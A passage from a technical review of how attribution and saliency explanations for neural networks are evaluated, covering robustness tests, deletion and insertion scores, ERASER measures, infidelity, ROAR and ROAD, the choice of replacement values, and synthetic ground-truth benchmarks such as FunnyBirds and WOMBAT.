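For Integrated Gradients, the problem lies more in the user's choice of reference than in the formula. A reference of 0 means black on the first scale and white on the second, so the two attributions are measured against different colors. If the user shifts the reference along with the input, the attributions can't change. But software that always uses zeros as the reference won't make this correction, and a user may not know how the data was prepared.

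Guided backpropagation passed this test, but an edge detector would pass too, because adding the same constant to every pixel doesn't move the edges. A related test in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) changes a network's weights without changing its function, and checks whether conclusions drawn from the gradients still hold.

### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly and moved each pixel up or down at random by an amount too small for people to see. The network's labels stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. But the 1,000 pixels that an explanation method ranked as most important before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average. This was true for the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares activity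 inside the network with its activity on a reference input.

This is less serious than it sounds, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels from an image of about 50,000 would share only 2% of their pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes left the overall shape of the maps much the same. People can also deliberately change an explanation without changing the prediction.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured robustness as the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input, among inputs close to the original. In one bad case, a network gave two nearly identical photographs of a bull mastiff probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but their gradient maps were very different. Random noise dramatically changed LIME and occlusion maps of handwritten digits. But LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear model,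 which suggests that the model is part of the cause.

### When is a changed explanation a fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues say their results do not show that the methods are broken. The gradient describes the network at a single input, so two neighbouring inputs can have very different gradients that are both correct.

The function max(x1, x2), which returns the larger of its two inputs, is an example. Its output is 0.51 at both (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51). With a reference of (0, 0), the attributions are:

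| Method | At (0.51, 0.50) | At (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.51, 0) | (0, 0.51) |
| Shapley values | (0.26, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.26) |

The gradient is correctly reversed, because a small increase in x1 raises the output at the first point but not at the second. The Shapley values hardly change, because they also account for what each feature does when the other is absent. The first of the four axioms in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires small input changes to produce small changes in the explanation. A rule like this would count against the gradient here, even though the gradient is accurate.

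Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right standard depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults should see that a network responds to background noise, even if the response differs from one image to the next. Someone using the network to learn about what it models needs to know which features it uses consistently. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation for that purpose may have to be more stable than the model.

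Some instability is clearly a fault of the method, as when LIME explains the same image differently from one run to the next. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives a more general criterion. If an explanation changes much more than the model does across a neighbourhood of inputs, it must be unfaithful somewhere in that neighbourhood, by at least an amount that depends on the difference between the two changes.

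The model can also make a large difference. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) altered texts slightly and compared the five words ranked most important before and after. The average overlap was 0.60 to 0.62 for the language models BERT and RoBERTa and 0.85 to 0.89 for four newer generative models. The paper attributes the instability to the type of model because LIME was even less stable than occlusion on BERT. But the generative models were also far larger, and LIME's instability on BERT alone does not rule out faults in both methods.

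*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes checking whether the prediction and the explanation are sensitive to the same parts of an image. Tan removed random parts of an image 5,000 times and recorded how much the model's confidence and the explanation changed each time. This gives each part of the image one sensitivity for the prediction and one for the explanation. The score is the rank correlation between the two sets of sensitivities.

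On MNIST, almost all methods averaged above 0.6. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.351, and Grad-CAM's 0.052 was hardly better than random maps. Tan also removed groups of weights instead of parts of the image. In this version, guided backpropagation was among the best methods on the MNIST network, at 0.29, and Grad-CAM was the worst, at 0.14. Grad-CAM had passed Adebayo and colleagues' test and guided backpropagation had failed it, so two tests of dependence on the weights can give opposite results.

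Tan's score can also penalise a correct explanation. In the bank model that refuses an applicant with either of two flaws, occlusion gives (0, 0) for an applicant who has both. If we remove the first flaw, the model still refuses the applicant, but occlusion now gives (0, 1) because the remaining flaw has become decisive. The explanation changed while the output stayed the same, and both explanations are right. Tan acknowledges that images with missing parts may also be a problem because they may be out of distribution. In a small study, 21 people gave high ratings to the two methods that scored best on ImageNet photographs, but such ratings measure plausibility.

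A changed explanation may therefore still be correct when the output stays the same. To find out, researchers have to alter the relevant features, run the model again, and check whether its behaviour around the input has changed.

### What a pass is worth

A method can pass randomisation and robustness tests without explaining anything. For example, a procedure could use a network's weights to seed a random-number generator, draw one picture of noise, and show that picture as the explanation of every input. The picture changes completely when the weights change, so the procedure passes both randomisation tests. It also passes the robustness tests, because the picture stays the same however the image changes. If the procedure ignores the constants in the first layer, it passes Kindermans and colleagues' test too.

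*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, lists the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity (faithfulness). This overstates what the test shows, because noise can pass it. Sarpong and Commey more accurately call the checks necessary but not sufficient. Robustness alone is no better as a target, because minimising sensitivity to the input can lead to a constant explanation (*What Makes a Good Explanation?*, 2022).

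A failure is more informative than a pass, provided that the correct map should have changed and the similarity measure can detect the change. If a trained classifier's map looks the same when all the weights are random, we can't use it to find out what the classifier learned. A failure can rule out a method for a particular network and task, but Yona and Greenfeld's results show that the same method may pass on another. To show that an explanation is right, we need evidence about which features the model uses.

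## How is faithfulness measured, and do the measures agree?

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing the features that an explanation marks as important and checking how much the model's output changes. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued that this is fairer than comparing a saliency map with a person's outline of the object. If a model recognises a car partly by the road under it, a correct map highlights the road and so scores worse against an outline of the car. But researchers turn the removal test into a score in several ways, and these scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

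### Deletion and insertion

The deletion curve starts from the full image. Software removes the pixels in order of importance, most important first, and records the model's output for the predicted class after each step. The insertion curve starts from an empty image, and the software adds the most important pixels first. If Sₖ is the set of k pixels that the explanation ranks highest, the scores are

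deletion = average of f(x without Sₖ) over all k
insertion = average of f(only Sₖ from x) over all k

A good explanation makes the output fall quickly in deletion and rise quickly in insertion, so lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Both scores depend only on the order of the attributions, so attributions of (0.9, 0.1) score the same as (0.51, 0.49).

Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value, but they started insertion from a blurred copy of the image. They noted that a classifier might mistake an oval patch of pixels added to a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring works poorly for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

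Deletion and insertion scores favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It treats deletion as the better test because it stays closer to the original image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split for networks that label every pixel of an image. A method that masks parts of the image and records the drop in output did best on deletion, while a variant of Grad-CAM with broader maps did best on insertion. The masking method had an advantage on deletion because it computes nearly the same thing as the test.

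### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Some explanations of text simply select a few words as the reason for the output. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, scores such a selection R with two measures:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)
sufficiency = f(x) − f(only R)

A high comprehensiveness score means the output depended on the selected words. For sufficiency, a low score is better, because it means the selected words alone keep the output high.

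Both measures also work for the bank's model. The applicant has a high card balance and an unpaid bill, and the model outputs 1, which means refusal. Suppose the explanation names only the balance.

| | Either flaw is enough | Both flaws are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output without the balance | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (best: 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Output with only the balance | 1 | 0 |
| Sufficiency (best: 0) | 0 | 1 |

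If either the balance or the bill is enough for a refusal, an explanation that cites only the balance scores perfectly on sufficiency but fails on comprehensiveness, because the bill alone still leads to a refusal. If a refusal requires both flaws, the same explanation scores perfectly on comprehensiveness but fails on sufficiency. All of these scores are correct, because sufficiency tests whether the balance was enough for the refusal and comprehensiveness tests whether it was necessary.

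An explanation that names both flaws gets perfect scores on both measures under both rules. The applicant still can't tell from it whether repairing one flaw would be enough, so perfect faithfulness scores don't rule out ambiguity. Longer selections also have an advantage, since selecting every word always gives a sufficiency score of 0. *ERASER* scores therefore need to be compared at equal length, and one version of them averages over selections from the top 1% to the top 50% of words.

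### Infidelity

Infidelity, which comes from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, treats the attributions as a forecast. The user chooses a distribution of changes to the input, and the measure compares the drop in output that the attributions predict with the actual drop:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions, and φ·I is the sum of each attribution times the change in its feature. The best possible score is 0.

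In the bank model where either flaw is enough, each method's infidelity depends on which flaws the user removes. If the user removes one flaw at a time, the output never drops. Shapley values of (0.5, 0.5) predict a drop of 0.5 each time, so their infidelity is 0.25, while occlusion's (0, 0) gets a perfect 0. If the user always removes both flaws, the output drops by 1. The Shapley values predict this drop and get 0, while occlusion predicts no drop and gets 1. If the user removes the balance alone, the bill alone, or both, equally often, the attributions with the lowest infidelity are (1/3, 1/3), which neither method gives.

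The same paper shows more generally that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for its own kind of change. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which a different explanation of the same output scores best on each of three measures: infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their model has four features and an output of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the output. Removing the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the selection R is the two features with the highest attributions.

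| Attributions | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly predict the effect of removing each feature alone, but keeping only the top two features preserves just 1 of the 20 points. Shanklin and colleagues designed the model to produce this conflict, so the example doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in real models.

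### Lost information or a strange image?

All these measures involve running the model on inputs with parts missing, which creates the substitution problem. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels is unlike the images the model was trained on, so the output may fall for that reason and not because the model has lost information it uses.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier trained on unaltered photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike those it was trained on.

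Developers could exploit the problem to make explanations look better. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper for text classifiers that detects when words have been removed from an input and changes the output only in those cases. On a dataset about clinical trials, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly selected words from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of its accuracy on complete texts, stayed at 58.2.

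### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem by retraining. Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set, and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.
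4. Prefer the explanation method whose removals lower accuracy most.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They used a deliberately wrong ranking that put the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

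They then tested 18 variants of explanation methods on photographs of general objects, birds and food, training five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad was no better. Only two related methods clearly succeeded, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

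The poor result came partly from ranking strongly negative attributions low. When Hooker and colleagues squared the attributions, so that these also ranked high, the basic methods slightly beat the random ranking. That is still weak for methods that use the trained weights.

### Does a retrained network test the original one?

ROAR judges an explanation of one network by the accuracy of another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels didn't matter or other pixels contained the same information.

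The second possibility can make a correct explanation look wrong. Suppose again that every applicant in the bank's records has both flaws or neither, and that the model uses only the card balance. If we remove the balance and retrain, the new model learns to use the unpaid bill and gets every case right, so the explanation fails ROAR. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That is true, but by then the test can't show which of them the original model used.

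The opposite error can happen too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved that an explanation can improve its ROAR score while losing all its information about the model. In a simplified version of their example, the label always equals x1, and x2 is an unrelated coin flip. A procedure that always marks x1, regardless of the model, gets the best possible score, because no network can recover the label without x1. But if a faulty model uses only x2, a correct explanation marks x2, and removing x2 doesn't lower the retrained network's accuracy.

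To see whether something similar happens with photographs, Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several explanation methods. Blurring uses neither the model nor the photograph, so it can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a hint of this, when smoothing one method's maps raised its ROAR result to the level of two methods with smoother maps.

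The blurring experiment isn't decisive by itself. Blurring averages out noise, so a blurred map may rank the pixels better even if it contains less information about the model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that the right amount of smoothing also lowers infidelity.

Song and colleagues' comparison of two random rankings is harder to dismiss. On photographs of birds, removing half of the pixels at random left accuracy at 71%, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it at only 28%. Neither removal uses any knowledge of the model, so ROAR partly measures the shape of the removed area. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels, so shape may explain some of these two methods' success. Random rectangles would have been a tougher baseline than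 random pixels.

### ROAD and the shape of the holes

The shape or position of the removed area can also reveal the answer. Suppose a network is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, but once the object is removed, a retrained network can still get the answer from the position of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the outlines of the removed areas classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network that had the full photographs.

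Their benchmark, ROAD (remove and debias), fills the holes so that they are hard to detect. Each missing pixel gets a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

pixel = (sum of the 4 direct neighbours)/6 + (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)/12

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones are all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If some neighbours are also missing, the software solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

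Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a constant value and retrained the model, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging was the worst of four related methods in one order and the best in the other. When they replaced the pixels using a new method of filling them in, the correlation rose to 0.61 and Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad averaging came first in both orders.

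With the new fill, retraining also became less important. The rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 or 0.94, depending on the order of removal. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

ROAD clearly improves consistency and requires less computation, but consistent rankings can all be biased in the same way. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons, even more often than it improved ROAR scores.

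### The choice of replacement

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 replacements for deleted pixels, including plain colours, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels, on more than 15 explanation methods for an ImageNet classifier. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed a great deal with the replacement.

They also showed that this happens even with linear models. In the earlier example, the score 2x1 + 3x2 is 13 at the input (5, 1). The gradient ranks x2 first, but Integrated Gradients and occlusion rank x1 first if zeros stand for missing features. We can then average the output over the two deletion steps, replacing deleted features with either zeros or random noise. The noise lowers a feature by between 0 and 1, or 0.5 on average.

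| Order of removal | Zeros: outputs after each step | Average | Noise: expected outputs after each step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 (Integrated Gradients, occlusion) | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 12, 10.5 | 11.25 |
| x2, then x1 (gradient) | 10, 0 | 5 | 11.5, 10.5 | 11 |

Lower scores are better, so Integrated Gradients and occlusion score best when the test sets features to zero, and the gradient scores best when the test uses noise. Setting a feature to zero removes its entire contribution, which depends on both its value and its weight. Noise shifts every feature by the same amount on average, so its effect depends only on the weights.

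Picard and colleagues mistakenly state the result for noise that raises the features. Raising the features in this example raises the output, so the lowest deletion score comes from reversing the gradient's order. The main point still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights. This point also fits Han and colleagues' finding that each group of methods did best under its own kind of alteration.

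The rankings by insertion looked much more stable. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network, using the distance between the network's internal activity on that image and on the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were out of distribution. Most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the images were still fairly normal. They concluded that insertion mostly measures how soon a method gets the image back to normal. The stability of its rankings is therefore only a weak reason to prefer it. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a stable alternative, but the resulting score also depended on the replacement.

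A good replacement should remove information without making the image strange. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both well. An image generator can fill the gap with a realistic background, but this can give a correct explanation a bad score. If a model recognises huskies by the snow around them, a correct explanation marks the snow. The generator then fills the gap with more snow, so the output hardly changes. ROAD's averages of neighbouring pixels could have the same effect in a large area of snow.

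Picard and colleagues propose making a different replacement image for each network. They search for an image that brings the activity just before the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the image contains nothing the network recognises. These images achieved a better trade-off between information and strangeness than the older replacements. But both were measured through the network's outputs and internal activity, which the search had pushed towards zero, so the search itself guaranteed some of the improvement. A photograph with part of such an image pasted into it may still be strange.

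### Breast scans

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested four ways to remove a patch from the input of a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. Three set the patch's brightness to black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values were more extreme than any brightness in the test scans. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the brightness unchanged and blocks the patch inside the network, so that no information passes from it to the other patches.

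The table shows deletion scores for a random ranking and three of the explanation methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the weights a transformer uses to mix information between patches. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately.

| Method (low is better) | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
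| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The methods are almost indistinguishable from a random ranking when tested with black patches, but all of them are clearly better than random when tested with attention masking. Someone who had used only black patches might have concluded that none of the methods worked.

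Poolpol and colleagues also stress that Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap the top two places. This swap is weaker evidence, since the two methods' scores never differ by more than 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that comparisons between methods can be unfair. Some maps for transformers show which patches the network attends to regardless of class, while Grad-CAM explains one particular class. For a fairer comparison, they averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes. Its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 of a map that shows only the last layer's attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from its maps being class-specific.

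The comparison used one dataset with 116 test scans, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, since a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one. But the ranking may differ for other networks.

Developers can also prepare a model for missing features during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to reconstruct texts in which a special mask symbol replaced some of the words. The model learns to treat the symbol as missing information, so masked inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This seems the cleanest solution to the substitution problem, though it doesn't help with existing models. Some patterns of masked words may also remain unfamiliar, because training masks words at random while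 an explanation selects them systematically.

### Incomplete or simply wrong?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that many disagreements between measures are not errors. They describe each measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Six are shown here. Deletion is shown in a closely related form that averages the drop in output instead of the output itself.

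| Measure | Comparison | What counts in favour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes to the input | a small squared gap between predicted and actual drop | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | a larger drop where the attributions add up to more | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | a large drop | one comparison |
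| Deletion | top features removed, in growing numbers | a large drop | average |
| Sufficiency | only the selected features kept | a high output | one comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored, in growing numbers | a high output | average |

ROAR does not fit the scheme, because it changes the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues' main argument is that faithfulness is incompletely specified until someone says what the explanation is for. They reason that a faithful explanation is an accurate one, but only a definite claim can be accurate, and people can read a list of features or attributions as several different claims. They work through the notices that American lenders send to refused applicants as an example.

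They contrast this with measurement error, as when two thermometers disagree about the temperature of a room and can't both be right. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are more like height and weight, which can differ without either being wrong. The bank example supports this view. An applicant who hopes to get the loan by paying one bill needs to know whether the refusal depended on that bill. An auditor who suspects that a high balance alone leads to refusal needs to know whether the balance was sufficient for the refusal.

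However, a measure can fit the scheme and still be bad. Examples include deletion with black patches and comprehensiveness for a classifier with the *Goodhart's Law* wrapper. Shanklin and colleagues don't deny that measures can also be unreliable, a problem that other researchers study statistically. They leave open whether the choice of replacement depends on purpose or is a source of error.

In much of the evidence on images, it looks like a source of error. A radiologist has no reason to ask what a network would do with a scan with patches darker than any real tissue. It is also hard to think of a purpose for which a random rectangle explains a network better than random pixels do. If a measure gives better scores for something no user could want, stating the purpose more clearly won't fix the measure.

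ROAR's bias toward compact shapes and the use of extreme replacement values are therefore flaws in measurement. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things. A useful test is whether the altered input describes a situation that somebody wants to know about. An application with a lower card balance passes, so the bank can choose its comparison to suit its purpose. A photograph with a grey hole usually fails, and researchers who use one should at least report results for several replacements and include random rectangles among the baselines.

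## Can explanations be checked against a right answer?

Removal tests judge an explanation indirectly, by what the model does with altered inputs. If researchers knew the right explanation, they could compare a method's output with it directly. But the right explanation can mean the features the model uses, the features that carry information about the outcome, or the features an expert would mark. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, give the example of a network that detects baseball bats in photographs. An expert would outline the bat, but the network may have learned to look for a player and a glove instead. All three carry information because they tend to appear together. A saliency map that highlights only the player and the glove would correctly show what this network uses, but it would omit the bat, which is also informative, and would not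 match the expert's outline.

### Networks with a known rule

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary trained network uses, so known-answer benchmarks use networks that researchers have made to follow a particular rule. Some researchers write the weights by hand. Others train a network on data in which only a planted feature predicts the label, and then check that the network relies on it.

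Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set the weights of an image classifier by hand. Its first layer detects small patterns of pixels, and the later layers combine them with AND, OR and NOT, so the researchers could trace each output back to the pixels behind it. For pixels that counted towards the output, guided backpropagation had a precision of 0.70 (roughly, the share of the pixels it marked that were correct) and a recall of 0.76 (the share of the correct pixels that it marked). For pixels that counted against the output, its precision was only 0.44. SmoothGrad's precision was almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.47.

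A handwritten network has no hidden quirks, but it may work very differently from a trained one. Two earlier benchmarks are closer to ordinary training. CLEVR-XAI, published in 2022, contributed relevance mass accuracy, the share of the total attribution that falls inside the correct region. A map that puts 8 of its 10 units of attribution on the right object scores 0.8. FunnyBirds, published in 2023, consists of computer-drawn birds in 50 classes, which differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. To measure how much a network relies on the wings, researchers redraw the bird without them and record the drop in the output.

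FunnyBirds avoids two problems with removing pixels from photographs. When the wings are removed, the software can draw whatever was behind them instead of leaving a grey hole. The training set also includes birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird is not out of distribution. Because researchers measure what the network relies on, they can check an explanation against a right answer even if the network learned the wrong rule.

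### Letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues planted their features in images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image could contain a white letter (A or B), a large box and a small box, all on a black background. They trained networks on seven labelling rules, two simple and five complex. Under one of the simple rules, the label is 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. One of the complex rules has two parts:

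- If the small box is present, the label is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it is not.
- If the small box is absent, the label is 1 for the letter B and 0 for the letter A.

Kim and colleagues checked that a network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every combination of objects, including images that differed in only one object. They then applied ten explanation methods. A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that the rule used for that combination.

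Most methods passed on average under the simple rules, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and a close relative of it did not. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, even when those objects were irrelevant to the rule. All the methods did worse under the complex rules. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in shares, only just reached one half on average. Only one variant of LRP succeeded on every combination, under one of the five rules.

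Integrated Gradients was among the best methods, yet it highlighted essentially every object in the example images, whichever rule the network followed, so a user who didn't know the rule couldn't have worked it out from the maps. Holmberg's participants had the same difficulty with their animals and hats, but in that study nobody could check what the network was using.

### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

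Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the FunnyBirds approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then converted each one into a time series by measuring the distance from its centre to successive points on its outline. They also made a table with three features, each varying in steps of 0.01, and a label that depends on a weighted sum of sine functions of the features.

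The right answer for a bird part was the drop in the network's output when the part was missing. For a feature in the table, it was the drop when the feature went down by one step. To score an explanation, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scaled the right answers and the explanation's attributions so that each list added up to 1. They then took the smaller of the two numbers for each feature and added these up, so a perfect score is 1. If the right answer is (0.5, 0.5) and the explanation is (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

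| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | not tested | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, sliding windows | not tested | 0.424 | not tested |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | not tested | 0.386 | not tested |
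| LORE (local rules) | not tested | not tested | 0.784 |

The gradient scores almost perfectly on the tabular data because the right answer there is the change in output after a very small change in one feature, which is almost the definition of a gradient. Integrated Gradients scores lower because it measures something different, comparing the input with a row of zeros. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the type of data, but the definition of the right answer also changed with the data.

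A method's settings also affect its score. Kernel SHAP scored 0.007 on the time series, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this was partly because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature. On the silhouettes, LIME came last in the table but first, at 0.932, on an AUC that tests whether a map ranks relevant points above random ones. A random map would score 0.5. LIME's superpixels separated the bird from the background well, but LIME often attributed importance to the wrong part of the bird.

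### Molecules

Chemists use graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and update each atom using information from its neighbours. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 such networks by hand so that each one detects a particular group of atoms, called a motif. They tested each network on real molecules that contain its motif and on more than five million that don't, and found no errors.

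They gave each network two alternative last steps. One takes the largest value the network computed for any atom. The other outputs 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it isn't. Both versions classified all the molecules correctly, so someone who saw only their decisions could not tell them apart. The scores below are AUCs for ranking motif atoms above other atoms, averaged over the 14 motifs.

| Method | Largest value | Present or absent |
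|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Changing the last step reduced the gradient's performance from almost perfect to chance, because saturation makes every slope 0 once the network has found the motif, which leaves the map blank. The last three methods in the table were designed for graphs. PGExplainer scores each bond using the activity of its two atoms in the final layer, but many of the relevant atoms in these networks have no activity there.

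With the second version, Integrated Gradients ranked every molecule's atoms perfectly for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the others, it failed on about 15% of molecules. Matuszek and colleagues traced some of these failures to the path from the reference to the input. In one molecule, a carbon atom outside the motif had no effect on the output, but it did when the whole molecule was at partial strength, close to the network's decision threshold. Integrated Gradients therefore credited the atom for its effect on partial-strength inputs, which can't be real molecules.

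Matuszek and colleagues then built a network to make this worse. Its extra layers pass along redundant information about neighbouring atoms, but its decisions on real molecules are unchanged. On this network, Integrated Gradients ranked the atoms perfectly for only 7.6% of the molecules, although its average AUC was still 0.97. Matuszek and colleagues warn against using WOMBAT to rank explanation methods, because it shows that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

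### A known rule can have several right answers

The network's rule is known in these benchmarks, but someone still has to decide how to turn it into attributions. For the bank model that refuses an applicant with either of two flaws, the benchmarks imply different answers when an applicant has both. Brandt and colleagues divide the credit between two active features in an OR, which gives (0.5, 0.5). The FunnyBirds procedure removes one part at a time, which gives (0, 0). WOMBAT counts all copies of a motif as relevant even if one would be enough, so the equivalent answer marks both flaws as fully relevant. An exact Shapley explanation would be right by Brandt and colleagues' standard and wrong by the FunnyBirds standard, and the reverse would be true of occlusion.

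The same problem affects the letters and boxes. In an image with both boxes and the letter B, Kim and colleagues count the boxes as relevant and the letter as irrelevant, because the two-part rule above ignores letters when the small box is present. The rule doesn't define the output for an empty image or for one with only the large box. If the network outputs 0 for both, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 for the large box, 0 for the small box and 0.5 for the letter. The letter gets credit because the network also outputs 1 for a B without the small box. The explanation therefore fails the test despite being exact, because only half of the attribution falls on the objects counted as relevant.

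This doesn't excuse all of the methods' poor results. Under any definition, a map that highlights everything under all seven rules is of little use, and a score of 0.007 is hard to justify. But a small difference between two methods on a known-answer benchmark may only reflect which one uses the benchmark's definition. Benchmark designers could avoid much of this problem by asking for something the rule determines, such as whether the output would change if a given object were removed.

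### Features that help the model but say nothing about the outcome

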